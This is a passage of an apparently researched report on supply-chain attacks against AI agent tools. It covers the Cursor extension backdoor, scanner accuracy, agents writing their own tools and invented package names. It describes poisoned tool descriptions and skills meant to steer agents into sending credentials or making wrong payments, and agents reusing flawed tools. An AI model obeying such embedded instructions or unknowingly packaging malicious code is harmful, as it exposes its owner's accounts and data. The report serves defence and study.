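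Cursor noticed the activity and replaced the credentials it knew were exposed, but the attackers already had another credential that let them publish extensions, as TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* recounts. They used it to put the altered extension directly into the cache from which the marketplace serves downloads. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Cursor's description of this step.

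The security company Phorion found the altered extension. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, without the user doing anything. It sent the attacker details about the machine, along with the names (but not the values) of up to 40 settings that looked like passwords or keys. It also added the attacker's SSH key to the machine and opened a connection that the attacker could use to log in.

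That last step often failed because the login works only if the machine accepts SSH connections, and the extension usually lacked the administrator rights to enable them. Phorion warned that the backdoor would still work on a Mac whose owner had already enabled remote login. At most 5,000 users received the extension, and the attacker could probably have logged in to far fewer machines.

Phorion first said it had found the extension on Open VSX, an independent marketplace that supplies extensions to many AI editors. A researcher at another security company disputed this, and TecnoAndroid later reported that Open VSX had not been compromised. Microsoft found no sign of the malicious version in its own marketplace or on npm, according to Mynavi News' summary of its analysis, *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026). Anthropic told Microsoft that its own systems had not been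 breached.

Cursor removed the extension, shut down its marketplace while it checked the other extensions, replaced its keys and had the attacker's server taken offline. It published its account of the cause on 13 November, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026). Uninstalling the extension left separate scripts running. Cursor advised affected users to isolate their machines, consider rebuilding them and replace every credential the machines could reach.

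This extension would have passed checks on publisher identity, popularity and past performance. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, the researcher who disputed Phorion's account, told Help Net Security, "Checking the publisher name doesn't help when the publisher is real." A client could have detected the substitution by comparing the file's hash with one Anthropic had published elsewhere. It would have needed to check updates as well as new installations, because many users probably received the extension as an automatic update.

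### What is familiar from npm and PyPI

Most of these methods are familiar from attacks on npm and PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. Attackers copy popular packages under similar names, publish harmless versions before malicious ones, and steal the credentials of honest publishers. In November 2025 a worm, a program that spreads by itself, infected about 700 npm packages by one security vendor's count. Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* compares the Cursor incident with the 2020 breach of SolarWinds, in which one trusted update gave attackers a way into thousands of organisations.

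Attackers targeted code editor extensions before skills became popular. SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft* reports a 2025 case in which a developer lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency after installing a fake extension from Open VSX. The extension did not do what it advertised, but the security company Kaspersky, which investigated, found that it ranked fourth in search results while the real one ranked eighth, probably because the fake had been updated more recently.

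Cybernews' *Vibe coders lose crypto after installing extensions on popular marketplaces* describes a plan that the security company Koi recovered from the group it blames for the theft. The plan was to use a script to inflate an extension's download count to 50,000. Koi also found that several AI editors recommended extensions that didn't exist on Open VSX, so an attacker could have registered the missing names. According to Koi Security's *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk*, the company claimed the names first and uploaded harmless placeholders. One of these got more than 500 installs even though its description said it was a placeholder. An agent that treats its editor's recommendations as evidence of safety could make the same mistake.

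### What instructions and an agent's permissions add

A poisoned description works when a model reads it, whereas an ordinary package can't do anything until a computer runs its code. This difference matters most with hosted services, whose code doesn't run on the user's machine. If the importer connects to a hosted currency converter, the converter's code can't access the firm's files or bank account, but the assistant can, and an attacker can use the converter's description to try to persuade the assistant to use that access.

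The difference is smaller for components that run locally. A malicious npm package on the owner's computer can usually read the same files as the assistant and can steal them without a language model. The assistant's access to accounts matters more. Password-stealing malware still has to get into the bank account and make a payment, but an attacker may only need to give a wrong account number to an assistant that already has permission to pay invoices.

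Written instructions are also harder to classify than code. Many legitimate skills include instructions for users to install another program first, as the malicious skills on ClawHub did. Whether the instruction is harmful depends on what the program does, which the skill's text may not reveal.

Hidden instructions are more flexible than malicious code but less reliable. Malicious code does much the same thing on every suitable machine, although bugs can stop it, as they partly did in the Cursor case. A hidden instruction works only on some models and some requests. An attack with a low success rate can still be profitable, however. If 5,000 agents load a poisoned description and 5% follow it, the attacker has 250 victims, and most owners of the other 4,750 agents will never notice the attempt.

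The cases with the best public evidence relied mainly on ordinary malware or altered code. The skills.sh campaign came closest to the attacks in the benchmarks, since it instructed agents to collect and send credentials. The benchmarks show that models are vulnerable to poisoned descriptions, but these cases don't show that criminals already use such descriptions on a large scale. Such attacks may be harder to notice, though, because they leave no malware behind.

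Agents also remove the delay between finding a component and installing it, which sometimes gives developers time to learn that it is malicious. An agent that finds, installs and uses a component within one task may finish before anyone has reported a problem.

A poisoned tool is also harder to clean up after than a malicious npm package. After either one, a firm would rebuild the computer and change its passwords. But after a poisoned tool, it would also have to review everything its assistant did while the tool's description was in the assistant's context window, including payments and emails that the bank and the mail server recorded as the firm's own.

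## Scanning components automatically and why it misses and misfires

Some registries try to catch malicious components with scanners, programs that examine each entry for signs of harm. ClawHub runs several, including Nvidia's SkillSpector and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, and shows the results beside each skill. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lists SkillsMP, which indexes more than four million skill files, among the marketplaces without a scanner.

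### Four ways to examine a component

Suppose a skill for paying Polish invoices includes a script that reads the owner's bank password and sends it over the internet.

The fastest scanners match patterns. They search a skill's files for text or code that often appears in attacks, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it. ClawHub's own rules take about 0.05 seconds per skill. Pattern-matching scanners can only find attacks that someone has written a rule for, and they may flag a harmless sentence that uses the same words as an attack.

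Other scanners, such as Cisco's skill-scanner for Python and shell scripts, trace data through the code without running it. Cisco's scanner could connect the line that reads the password with a later line that sends it out, but it couldn't determine whether the destination is the owner's bank.

A language model can read both a skill's instructions and its code and compare them with what the skill is supposed to do. AI-Infra-Guard has an agent collect the files, look for problems and then review its own findings to remove false alarms. A free tool called skill-vetter has a coding agent judge whether each permission suits the skill's purpose. This kind of scanner could conclude that a skill for paying invoices needs a bank login but one for converting currency doesn't.

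The last method is to run the component in isolation and watch it. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes SandScope, a tool that plants fake secrets with unique markers in files and settings. It then starts an MCP server, calls some of its tools and searches the output for the markers. In a test on 100 code repositories, SandScope completed basic scans for only 35. It then scanned 33 of those again more thoroughly and found marked data in the output of 12. Some of that data may have been text that SandScope itself had passed to the tool, which a harmless tool might repeat.

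SandScope also avoids tools that appear to delete or change things, so it would probably skip the payment function that matters most to the importer. Tan and colleagues stress that a scan with no findings doesn't prove a server is safe.

### Results in tests

Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Each cell of the table shows the percentage of malicious skills the scanner missed, then the percentage of harmless skills it flagged.

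| Scanner | Rules only | With Qwen3.6 | With GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | 92.6 / 0.0 | – | – |
| skillscan-security | 14.9 / 50.4 | – | – |
| skill-scanner (Cisco) | 63.9 / 12.0 | 4.9 / 17.8 | 11.9 / 16.6 |
| SkillSpector (Nvidia) | 48.0 / 17.3 | 31.3 / 7.0 | 5.8 / 22.2 |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | – | 12.5 / 13.6 | 13.9 / 8.5 |
| skill-vetter | – | 7.0 / 6.3 | 5.4 / 30.8 |

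Adding a language model helped a lot, especially when an attack consisted of written instructions. In one set of such attacks, Cisco's scanner caught 7.5% with rules alone and 96.8% with Qwen3.6 added. GPT-5.4 cost far more to run than Qwen3.6, a small open model, but wasn't consistently better. With skill-vetter, GPT-5.4 caught slightly more malicious skills than Qwen3.6 but flagged almost five times as many harmless ones. No marketplace in the study used the most accurate combination, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6.

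Researchers made most of the malicious skills in this test, and the scanners generally did worse on the 243 from real marketplaces. The labels for real skills were also uncertain. Yang and colleagues reviewed 157 that earlier researchers had labelled malicious and confirmed only 95.

A scanner's results can also vary widely from one test to another. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's scanner without a language model caught 91% of malicious skills and flagged 55% of harmless ones. In Yang and colleagues' test, it caught 36% and flagged 12%. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports that the SkillFortify scanner caught 250 of 270 malicious skills with no false alarms. But its developers had generated the harmless skills themselves, and those were probably much easier to clear than real ones that handle passwords and payments.

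MCP servers have been harder to scan. One reason, according to Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *When MCP Servers Attack*, is that an attacker can combine a few dozen parts into a huge number of different servers. They generated 120 malicious servers this way, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack, and ran two scanners on them. One scanner, mcp-scan, caught four. It concentrates on tool descriptions and ignores most other parts of a server. It also has to launch the server, so malicious start-up code runs before the scan is finished.

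AI-Infra-Guard, running on GPT-4o, caught all ten servers with malicious start-up code but did poorly on misleading text. Each scan took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50. AI-Infra-Guard may now do better on servers, since GPT-4o is an old model and the table shows better results for the scanner on skills.

### Results on real registries

The first problem with scanning real registries is the number of alarms. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) ran existing scanners on MCPZoo, their collection of 64,611 MCP servers. The scanners reported 96.89% of servers as risky, but when the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct.

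A warning that applies to 96.89% of servers is almost useless for choosing between them. Even if every malicious server were flagged, a flagged server would be only 1.03 times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random (1/0.9689).

Other scans flag far fewer servers, partly because they look for something narrower. In *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (2025), the malware-scanning service VirusTotal reports that its AI tool flagged nearly 8% of servers as possibly malicious. It also warns that careless programming can produce the same signs as bad intent.

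Scanners also miss real attacks. After the malware campaigns of early 2026, ClawHub began screening skills with VirusTotal and its own reviewer, ClawScan. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the marketplace between February and May and found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. Two installed programs that steal data from Macs. A third recommended financial products through links that earned its publisher a commission, and a fourth had agents pool cryptocurrency in a scheme to profit from launching new tokens.

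One of the two data-stealing skills had a "Pass" verdict until mid-May, although it used the same kind of lure as more than 300 skills in the original campaign. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. We can't estimate how often the screening fails from five skills in a marketplace of tens of thousands, since nobody knows how many others it missed or stopped.

### Why most alarms are false

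Even an accurate scanner raises mostly false alarms if malicious components are rare. In a registry of 10,000 components, 200 of them malicious, a scanner that catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones would raise 180 correct alarms and 980 false ones.

```
Correct alarms:  0.90 × 200   = 180
False alarms:    0.10 × 9,800 = 980
All alarms:      180 + 980    = 1,160
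Share correct:   180 / 1,160  = 16%
Missed:          200 − 180    = 20
```

About five of every six alarms are therefore false. That share depends heavily on how common malicious components are. Koi's mid-February count put the proportion of malicious skills on ClawHub at 8%. By the end of May, ClawHub's own automated review rated only 0.3% of skills malicious. The two counts used different criteria, and ClawHub had removed many malicious skills in between. The table applies the same scanner to both rates.

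| Malicious components in 10,000 | Alarms | Correct alarms | Share correct | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1,640 | 720 | 44% | 80 |
| 200 | 1,160 | 180 | 16% | 20 |
| 30 | 1,024 | 27 | 3% | 3 |

As a marketplace removes malicious skills, a larger share of the remaining alarms will be false, and reviewers may start to ignore them.

This is also why a scanner can do much better in tests than in use. In Yang and colleagues' test, 96% of the alarms from skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 were correct, but 60% of the skills tested were malicious. In the registry with 200 malicious components, the same scanner would raise about 802 alarms, of which 186 (23%) would be correct.

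A registry could run two scanners and act only when both flag a component. If each were as accurate as the scanner in the first example and their errors were independent, both would flag 260 components, of which 162 (62%) would be malicious. But the registry would miss 38 malicious components instead of 20.

### Scanners that disagree

In practice, scanners agree much less often than this calculation assumes. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared scans by VirusTotal, a set of pattern rules and SkillSpector on 67,453 ClawHub skills. At least one scan flagged 35,600 skills, but all three flagged only 468 of them. For 82% of the flagged skills, only one scan raised an alarm.

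The same thing happened on skills.sh. *Context Matters* (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills, and all five flagged only 33 of them.

Much of the disagreement arises because the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal combines the results of about 70 antivirus engines, which look for known malware in files, but only about a fifth of the ClawHub skills came with any files besides their instructions. SkillSpector mostly looks for excessive permissions and undisclosed behaviour. The table shows the percentage of skills that each scan flagged, grouped by ClawHub's final verdict.

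| ClawHub's verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Pattern rules | SkillSpector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 32.7 |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7 | 12.0 | 75.3 |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8 | 12.6 | 6.8 |

SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206 malicious skills, so a rule that required all three scans to agree would have caught at most 14. No scan flagged 50 of the 206, and ClawHub reached its verdict on those from other information, such as where the skill came from. A language model, almost always GPT-5.5, produces the verdicts, so the table shows how the scans relate to ClawHub's decisions and doesn't measure the scans' accuracy. Koc and colleagues work for the organisations behind ClawHub and SkillSpector, but their findings are hardly favourable to either.

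Some verdicts also depend on what a marketplace considers harmful. ClawHub rated one browser tool malicious because it promotes bypassing websites' bot checks, although it may not harm the person who installs it. ClawHub also rated a trusted OpenClaw developer's skill for controlling televisions suspicious because it could receive commands through channels it didn't clearly disclose.

### Limits that better scanners won't remove

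No scanner can correctly classify every program as harmful or harmless. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can decide whether any given program will eventually finish, but a perfect scanner for harmful behaviour would provide one. To learn whether program P finishes, someone could write a second program that runs P in a sealed simulation and then deletes the user's files. The second program does harm only if P finishes, so scanning it would show whether P finishes.

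A scanner can reach the right answer for many programs, but for some it has to miss harm, raise a false alarm or give no answer. Scanners that are guaranteed to catch every case of a certain kind of harm usually raise more false alarms, because they have to account for things the program might do but never does.

This limit probably explains few of the errors in the tests. A more common problem is that the same action can be proper or harmful depending on what the user wants. Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings behind false alarms, and 36% involved access to passwords, keys or local settings. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending an access key to the service that had issued it, which is how logging in normally works. The importer's payment skill would also have to send the bank a key that the bank had issued.

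Warnings about data leaving the machine are similarly hard to interpret. SkillSpector raised one for 2.9% of the skills that ClawHub classified as clean and 3.9% of those it classified as suspicious. An email summariser has to send its summaries somewhere, and the scanner can't determine whether the owner chose the destination.

When scanners that use a language model miss an attack, it is also usually because they misjudge intent. In about three quarters of these misses, the scanner found the problem but rated it as minor or dismissed it. A registry could set its scanners to treat more findings as serious, but many of the findings they dismiss are harmless.

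Written instructions are also hard to scan because their effect depends on the agent that reads them. Zhao and colleagues tested a tool with a misleading description on GPT-4o in two applications. The attack worked 100% of the time in one and never in the other. When they gave the first application the second one's standing instructions, the success rate dropped to 6.7%. Registry operators don't know which model or application will load a component, or which other tools will be available alongside it.

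Ordinary instructions can also resemble an attack. One harmless skill contained the line "do not ask the user for permission to proceed to phase 3", which only told the agent to continue to the next step of its task. A scanner treated the line as an attempt to bypass the owner's approval.

Half of the servers in the official MCP registry in August were available only as hosted services, which are the hardest to examine. A scanner can't read their code, so it can only send them requests and study the replies. Padilla (2026) used this method in July for *Exposed by Design*, confirming 640 live servers on the public internet, testing 414 and finding 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. About 92% of the tested servers did not use OAuth, a standard way of controlling access. This may be fine for a public weather service, but it is dangerous for a server that can run commands.

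Evidence from outside a server is often indirect. Padilla inferred that one server was trying to reach a private address in its cloud provider's network because it took 11.9 seconds to reply instead of the usual 0.3. Padilla's tests also looked for security weaknesses, not dishonest operators. A well-secured payment service whose operator keeps a copy of every invoice would probably return normal replies to these tests.

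### When a component changes after the scan

A component may change after a registry scans it and before an agent uses it. In June 2026 the security company AIR published a test of this weakness. It had created a skill called `brand-landingpage`, supposedly to help users design a web page with Google's Stitch. The skill referred agents to an outside web page that AIR controlled, and AIR changed that page after the skill passed review.

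AIR, which sells security products, said that every scanner it tried had marked a fake agent skill safe and that the skill had reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts (The Hacker News, 2026). *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these scanners included Cisco's and Nvidia's. AIR said the skill only collected users' email addresses. Both articles attribute the number of agents to AIR.

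Part of AIR's account has independent support. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) traced the skill on GitHub and found the request to add it to a public collection, the review and the skill's file. The file contained no malicious code and was still online on 23 September, three months after AIR's report. This makes it plausible that scanners passed the skill, but GitHub's records don't show how many agents used it or what they received from the outside page. A client can pin a skill's files, but the pages they link to can still change.

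Registries can rescan components, but they have to decide which ones and how often. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) recorded each change to server entries in the official MCP registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026. Within 30 days, about 12% of entries changed in some way, but only 3.3% changed their description.

An obvious way to save money is to recheck the servers that have changed most often before. Bharti found that rechecking the top 5% would catch only about 20% of the previously seen servers whose descriptions later changed. Past changes do help to predict future ones. Servers whose description had changed before had a 13.8% chance of changing it again in the next period, compared with 2.8% for the rest. But only about 5% of servers had any such history, so most changes came from the much larger group without one:

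```
With a history:     0.05 × 13.8% = 0.69%
Without a history:  0.95 × 2.8%  = 2.66%
Share caught:       0.69 / (0.69 + 2.66) = 21%
```

Servers that had just joined the registry accounted for about half of the changes, and they had no history to rank them by. If we include them, the 5% budget caught only about 10% of the servers whose descriptions changed.

Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and rescanning the whole registry periodically. Hash changes would have triggered about 39 rechecks a day in the last 30 days of the study. Even at the $0.50 per scan that Zhao and colleagues paid, these would cost about $20 a day. But the descriptions in this study are summaries of at most 100 characters that publishers give the registry. Bharti did not observe the tool descriptions that servers send to agents, which are what an attacker would want to change, or the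 tools' code.

### Why scanning is still worthwhile

Scanning costs little compared with the damage an attack can do. With skill-vetter and Qwen3.6, checking 10,000 skills would cost about $12, or about a tenth of a cent each. Reviewing the alarms costs much more. If a person spent 15 minutes on each of the 1,160 alarms in the first example, the work would take 290 hours.

A registry can reduce this work by using different scanners for different decisions. ClawHub's own rules flagged none of the 591 harmless skills in Yang and colleagues' test, so a registry could reasonably block any skill that matches them immediately and let the publisher appeal. The rules would catch only about 15 of 200 malicious skills, but these would include some of the crudest attacks, and no reviewer would have to look at them first. A language model could then examine the remaining skills and send the worst cases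 to a person.

Scanners can also improve with better instructions or more evidence. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to address the mistakes they had found, and this improved its combined score for misses and false alarms in eight of nine tests. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, an AI reviewer that read only each skill's text raised 21 false alarms. When it also received a record of what each skill did when run, it raised five and caught 79% of the malicious skills. Adding the results of a code scan raised the share caught to 85% without increasing the number of false alarms.

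A clean result lowers the risk for the importer's assistant but doesn't prove that a component is safe. In the first example, 2% of components are malicious before the scan. Of the 8,840 that pass, 20 are malicious, or about 0.2%. The assistant's risk is probably higher than that because attackers write descriptions to get their tools chosen. If agents choose a given malicious component ten times as often as a given harmless one, about 17% of the components they choose would be malicious without the scan and about 2% with it.

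## Having the agent write its own tool

The importer's assistant could write its own tool instead of taking one from a stranger. A current model can write a small program that reads the amount on a Polish invoice. No publisher could then mislead the assistant with a false description, and no extra company would see the invoice.

### From a missing tool to a stored one

*MCP-Zero* (2025), which presents a way for agents to search for tools, suggests that an agent look for an existing tool first and build one only if nothing fits. If the assistant's search finds nothing suitable, it has to specify the missing function. The tool-writing prompt in *Mem²Evolve* (2026) has slots for a name, a description, the core logic, the inputs and the output format. From a specification like this, the model might write the following code:

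```python
from decimal import Decimal

def read_polish_amount(text):
    """Turn an amount such as '4 250,00 zł' into a number."""
    text = text.replace("zł", "").replace(" ", "")
    return Decimal(text.replace(",", "."))
```

The assistant then runs the code on examples with known answers. Here, the code correctly converts "4 250,00 zł" to 4250.00. If a test fails, the model reads the error, changes the code and tries again. Once the tests pass, the assistant adds a description and a schema, often by wrapping the function as an MCP server, and stores the tool where it can find it later.

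This function has a mistake that the test doesn't reveal. If a supplier writes the same amount as "4.250 zł", the function returns 4.25, and the assistant pays a thousandth of the bill without seeing an error.

Most of this loop goes back to three systems from 2023. Large Language Models as Tool Makers (LATM) had a powerful model make each tool once and a cheaper model use it many times, according to *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026). CREATOR wrote tools for the problem at hand, and Voyager, which played Minecraft, built up a collection of them. *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (2026) describes tools like CREATOR's as typically short-lived. Some newer systems still make short-lived tools. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) reports that one of them, Live-SWE-agent, builds tools while fixing a software bug and reuses them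 mainly while working on that same bug.

### Systems that build and keep tools

Alita, a 2025 system, searches the web for code, copies GitHub repositories, sets up the software they need and runs the result. It can keep what it builds as MCP servers. *Phronix* (2026) reports that Alita solved 75.15% of the GAIA research tasks on the first attempt. The score is for the whole agent, so it doesn't show how much the self-made tools contributed.

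*LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolMaker, which turns the code published with scientific papers into tools. A user supplies a short description of the task, a link to the code and an example input. ToolMaker installs the code in a container, saves a snapshot, writes a function and runs it on the example. A model checks whether the output is plausible. If it isn't, ToolMaker diagnoses the error, restores the snapshot and tries again with notes on the failed attempt.

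ToolMaker, running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, produced correct tools for 12 of 15 tasks, most of them medical. With so few tasks, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 93%.

The best evidence from daily use comes from Amazon. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that diagnoses alarms on warehouse loading docks by following a written procedure with 44 checks. The agent used to write new code for each check every time an alarm went off. Now a separate system writes one tool per check in advance.

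The system first has an agent carry out the check on live data and records the agent's steps. A model then writes the tool from this record and the procedure, tests it on cases with known answers, and has up to three rounds to repair it. The table shows, for each of four models, the percentage of its tools that correctly answered all of the 100 to 200 cases held back for the final test.

| Method | GLM-4.7 | GLM-5 | Qwen3 235B | GLM-4.7 Flash |
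|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure only | 75.7 | 76.8 | 74.2 | 56.4 |
| Procedure and record | 84.9 | 83.4 | 71.6 | 60.4 |
| Procedure and repairs | 89.3 | 88.0 | 79.9 | 58.7 |
| Procedure, record and repairs | 94.5 | 93.6 | 81.1 | 65.8 |

The tools reduced the agent's median response time by 42%. On 1,500 past alarms, they lowered the error rate from 2.8% to 1.8% with one model and from 1.7% to 0.8% with another. The agent had used them on more than 5,000 real alarms by the time of the paper.

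Four of the 44 checks caused almost all the remaining errors. For three of them, neither the procedure nor the examples covered unusual data such as missing values, so the repair loop had no failure to fix. The invoice function has the same problem with "4.250 zł". When Kujanpää and colleagues added examples and clarified the procedure, the share of fully correct tools rose to 99.9% in a test with Claude Opus 4.6.

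### Skills written by agents and by people

An agent can also write skills, but instructions are harder to test than a function. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with no skills, with human-written skills and with self-written skills. Its 87 tasks cover areas such as finance, science and office work, and a program checks every result. Human-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and software. Li and colleagues tested self-written skills on three of these combinations, with the following pass rates in percent.

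| Agent | No skill | Self-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Agents scored lower when they wrote their own skills than when they had none. In 10 of the 12 runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never opened the skill it had written. That explains why the skills didn't help, but not why scores fell below the baseline. In some Claude Code runs, writing the skill took up effort that should have gone into the task.

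Other skills contained errors stated as fact. One gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres, and the agent's answers were wrong by a factor of 1,000. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, so this skill may have been less wrong than it seemed.

In an earlier version of SkillsBench, self-written skills lowered scores by much less, 1.3 points on average, according to *SoK* (2026). That version used different tasks and models, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns against comparing scores across versions.

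The human-written skills were also better than what an assistant would usually find in a registry. Li and colleagues chose them from the top quarter for quality and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), performance dropped substantially when agents had to decide which skills to load and pick them out from distractors.

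Self-written skills improve a lot when the agent can test them. In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent tried out a skill, worked out why attempts failed and proposed up to four revisions. A separate reviewer rejected revisions that changed nothing important, never got used or didn't work. The table shows pass rates in percent with GPT-6 Luna on 83 SkillsBench tasks and in two of the eight subject areas.

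| Skill | All tasks | Finance (9 tasks) | Mathematics (5 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 28.9 | 36.0 |
| Self-written, untested | 42.9 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| Human-written | 56.4 | 37.8 | 40.0 |
| Self-written, tested and reviewed | 60.7 | 26.7 | 92.0 |

Tested skills beat human-written ones overall. The comparison somewhat favours the tested skills, though, because the system tuned a separate one for each task, while people wrote theirs for a whole class of problems. In finance, the area closest to the importer's needs, agents did slightly worse with the tested skills than with no skill, but nine tasks are too few to be conclusive.

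Agents can also damage good skills by rewriting them. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, asked six models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, to improve human-written skills over 30 rounds without any test results. The average pass rate on SkillsBench fell by 7.1 points after one round and 14.6 after 30.

The researchers also asked each model to write ten skills on the same topic without seeing the original. Points in the original that appeared in all ten survived the rewriting 84% of the time, compared with 23% for points that appeared in none. Restoring the lost points that appeared in none of the ten recovered most of the lost performance on SkillsBench. If the importer's accountant adds a note that one supplier shows credit notes as positive amounts, an assistant tidying up the skill would probably drop that note and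 keep the general advice it could have written itself.

### When writing is the better choice

Writing a tool costs more at the start than borrowing one, so it makes most sense for a job that recurs often. At Amazon, writing all 44 tools took about 800,000 tokens. The tools reduced the text that the agent's models wrote for each alarm from 14,998 tokens to 6,225, so the library paid for itself fairly quickly:

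```
800,000 / (14,998 − 6,225) = about 91 alarms
```

This is a rough estimate, since the model that wrote the tools is larger than the one that uses them, and the sum leaves out the time people spent preparing test cases and reviewing tools. Skills can take more tokens. Tao and colleagues' system read an average of 8.7 million tokens to optimise one skill. Spread over the first year's 48 Polish invoices, that is about 180,000 tokens per invoice. A simple function like the one above would take far fewer.

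Testing works best when the right answer is easy to check, as it is with an invoice total. But a few tests can miss even a frequent error. If a tool misreads one invoice in ten, it has a 35% chance of reading ten randomly chosen invoices correctly (0.9¹⁰), and practically no chance of reading 100 correctly. The importer might have only ten old invoices to test with. A widely used invoice reader would have processed far more formats, and other customers might already have reported its mistakes.

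Code the assistant writes can't replace every outside service. The assistant can write a program that fills in a payment order, but only a bank or payment company can move the money. It can write a currency converter, but it still needs today's exchange rate. Wölflein and colleagues note that in medicine, privacy rules often keep agents from getting the data they would need to build a tool from scratch. ToolMaker avoids this problem by using published code, but that again requires trusting code written by strangers.

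The importer could therefore have its assistant write the invoice reader and pay through its own bank. Nobody else would need access to both the firm's mail and its money.

### Invented package names

The code an agent writes often depends on packages from npm or PyPI, and models sometimes name packages that don't exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone can register a package under such a name and wait for agents or developers to install it.

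In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models about 40,000 programming questions each in April 2026 and checked the packages the models named against the live registries in November.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions (%) | Answers with an invented name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 2.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 2.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 3.39 |
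| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 2.66 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 2.15 |

In a 2024 study with the same questions, commercial models invented an average of 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, and open models 21.7%. The best open models have therefore caught up with the best commercial ones, which have barely improved. Small models are still much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 39% of the package names it gave across four programming languages. None of these models is among the strongest of December 2026.

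All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. However, the registries' rules bar outsiders from registering some of these names.

Churilov did not test agents that can run code or look up package names. An agent that tries to install a package that doesn't exist gets an error and can correct itself, but it no longer gets that error once an attacker has registered the name.

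So far, few people seem to register these names. Of the 2,282 that Churilov's models invented, 25 had appeared in a registry about six months later, and at least one of those carried malware. If models mention the registered names about as often as the others, roughly one answer in 3,400 would include a newly registered name, usually one not known to be malicious. Attackers would try to raise that rate by registering the names that models invent most often.

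This estimate leaves out fake packages that already existed when the model answered, since Churilov counted a name as invented only if no package had that name then. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) suggests that this omission matters, at least for small models run on a user's own computer. Half of the wrong names those models produced already belonged to low-quality or look-alike packages on PyPI.

An assistant should therefore do more than check that a package exists. It could install packages only from an approved list, or avoid them where it can. The invoice function doesn't need to install any, because `decimal` comes with Python.

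### Flawed tools that agents reuse

A mistake in a stored tool can affect every task the agent uses it for, unlike a mistake in code written for a single task. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive file into a folder, and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. The second was similar but potentially dangerous, such as unpacking an archive that could contain a file path designed to overwrite something outside the folder.

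Agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, with rates from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. The tool was vulnerable in slightly more than half of the unsafe cases. In the rest, the agent used a sound tool carelessly, for instance by skipping a safety check. Shao and colleagues chose the tasks to expose known weaknesses, and a language model judged the results, so the average doesn't predict how often ordinary tools are unsafe. It also doesn't show whether writing new code for the second task would have been safer than reusing a tool.

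A tool that works for one purpose can also be wrong for another. One agent made a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

Agents that build tools from public code can also take in malware. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects, making 371 samples, and asked six models to turn them into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.28% of the time. Telling agents to assess each project's safety first raised that model's refusal rate to 69.0% and another's from 2.70% to 68.5%, but nearly a third of the malicious projects still got through. All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier.

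### Checking tools before and after storage

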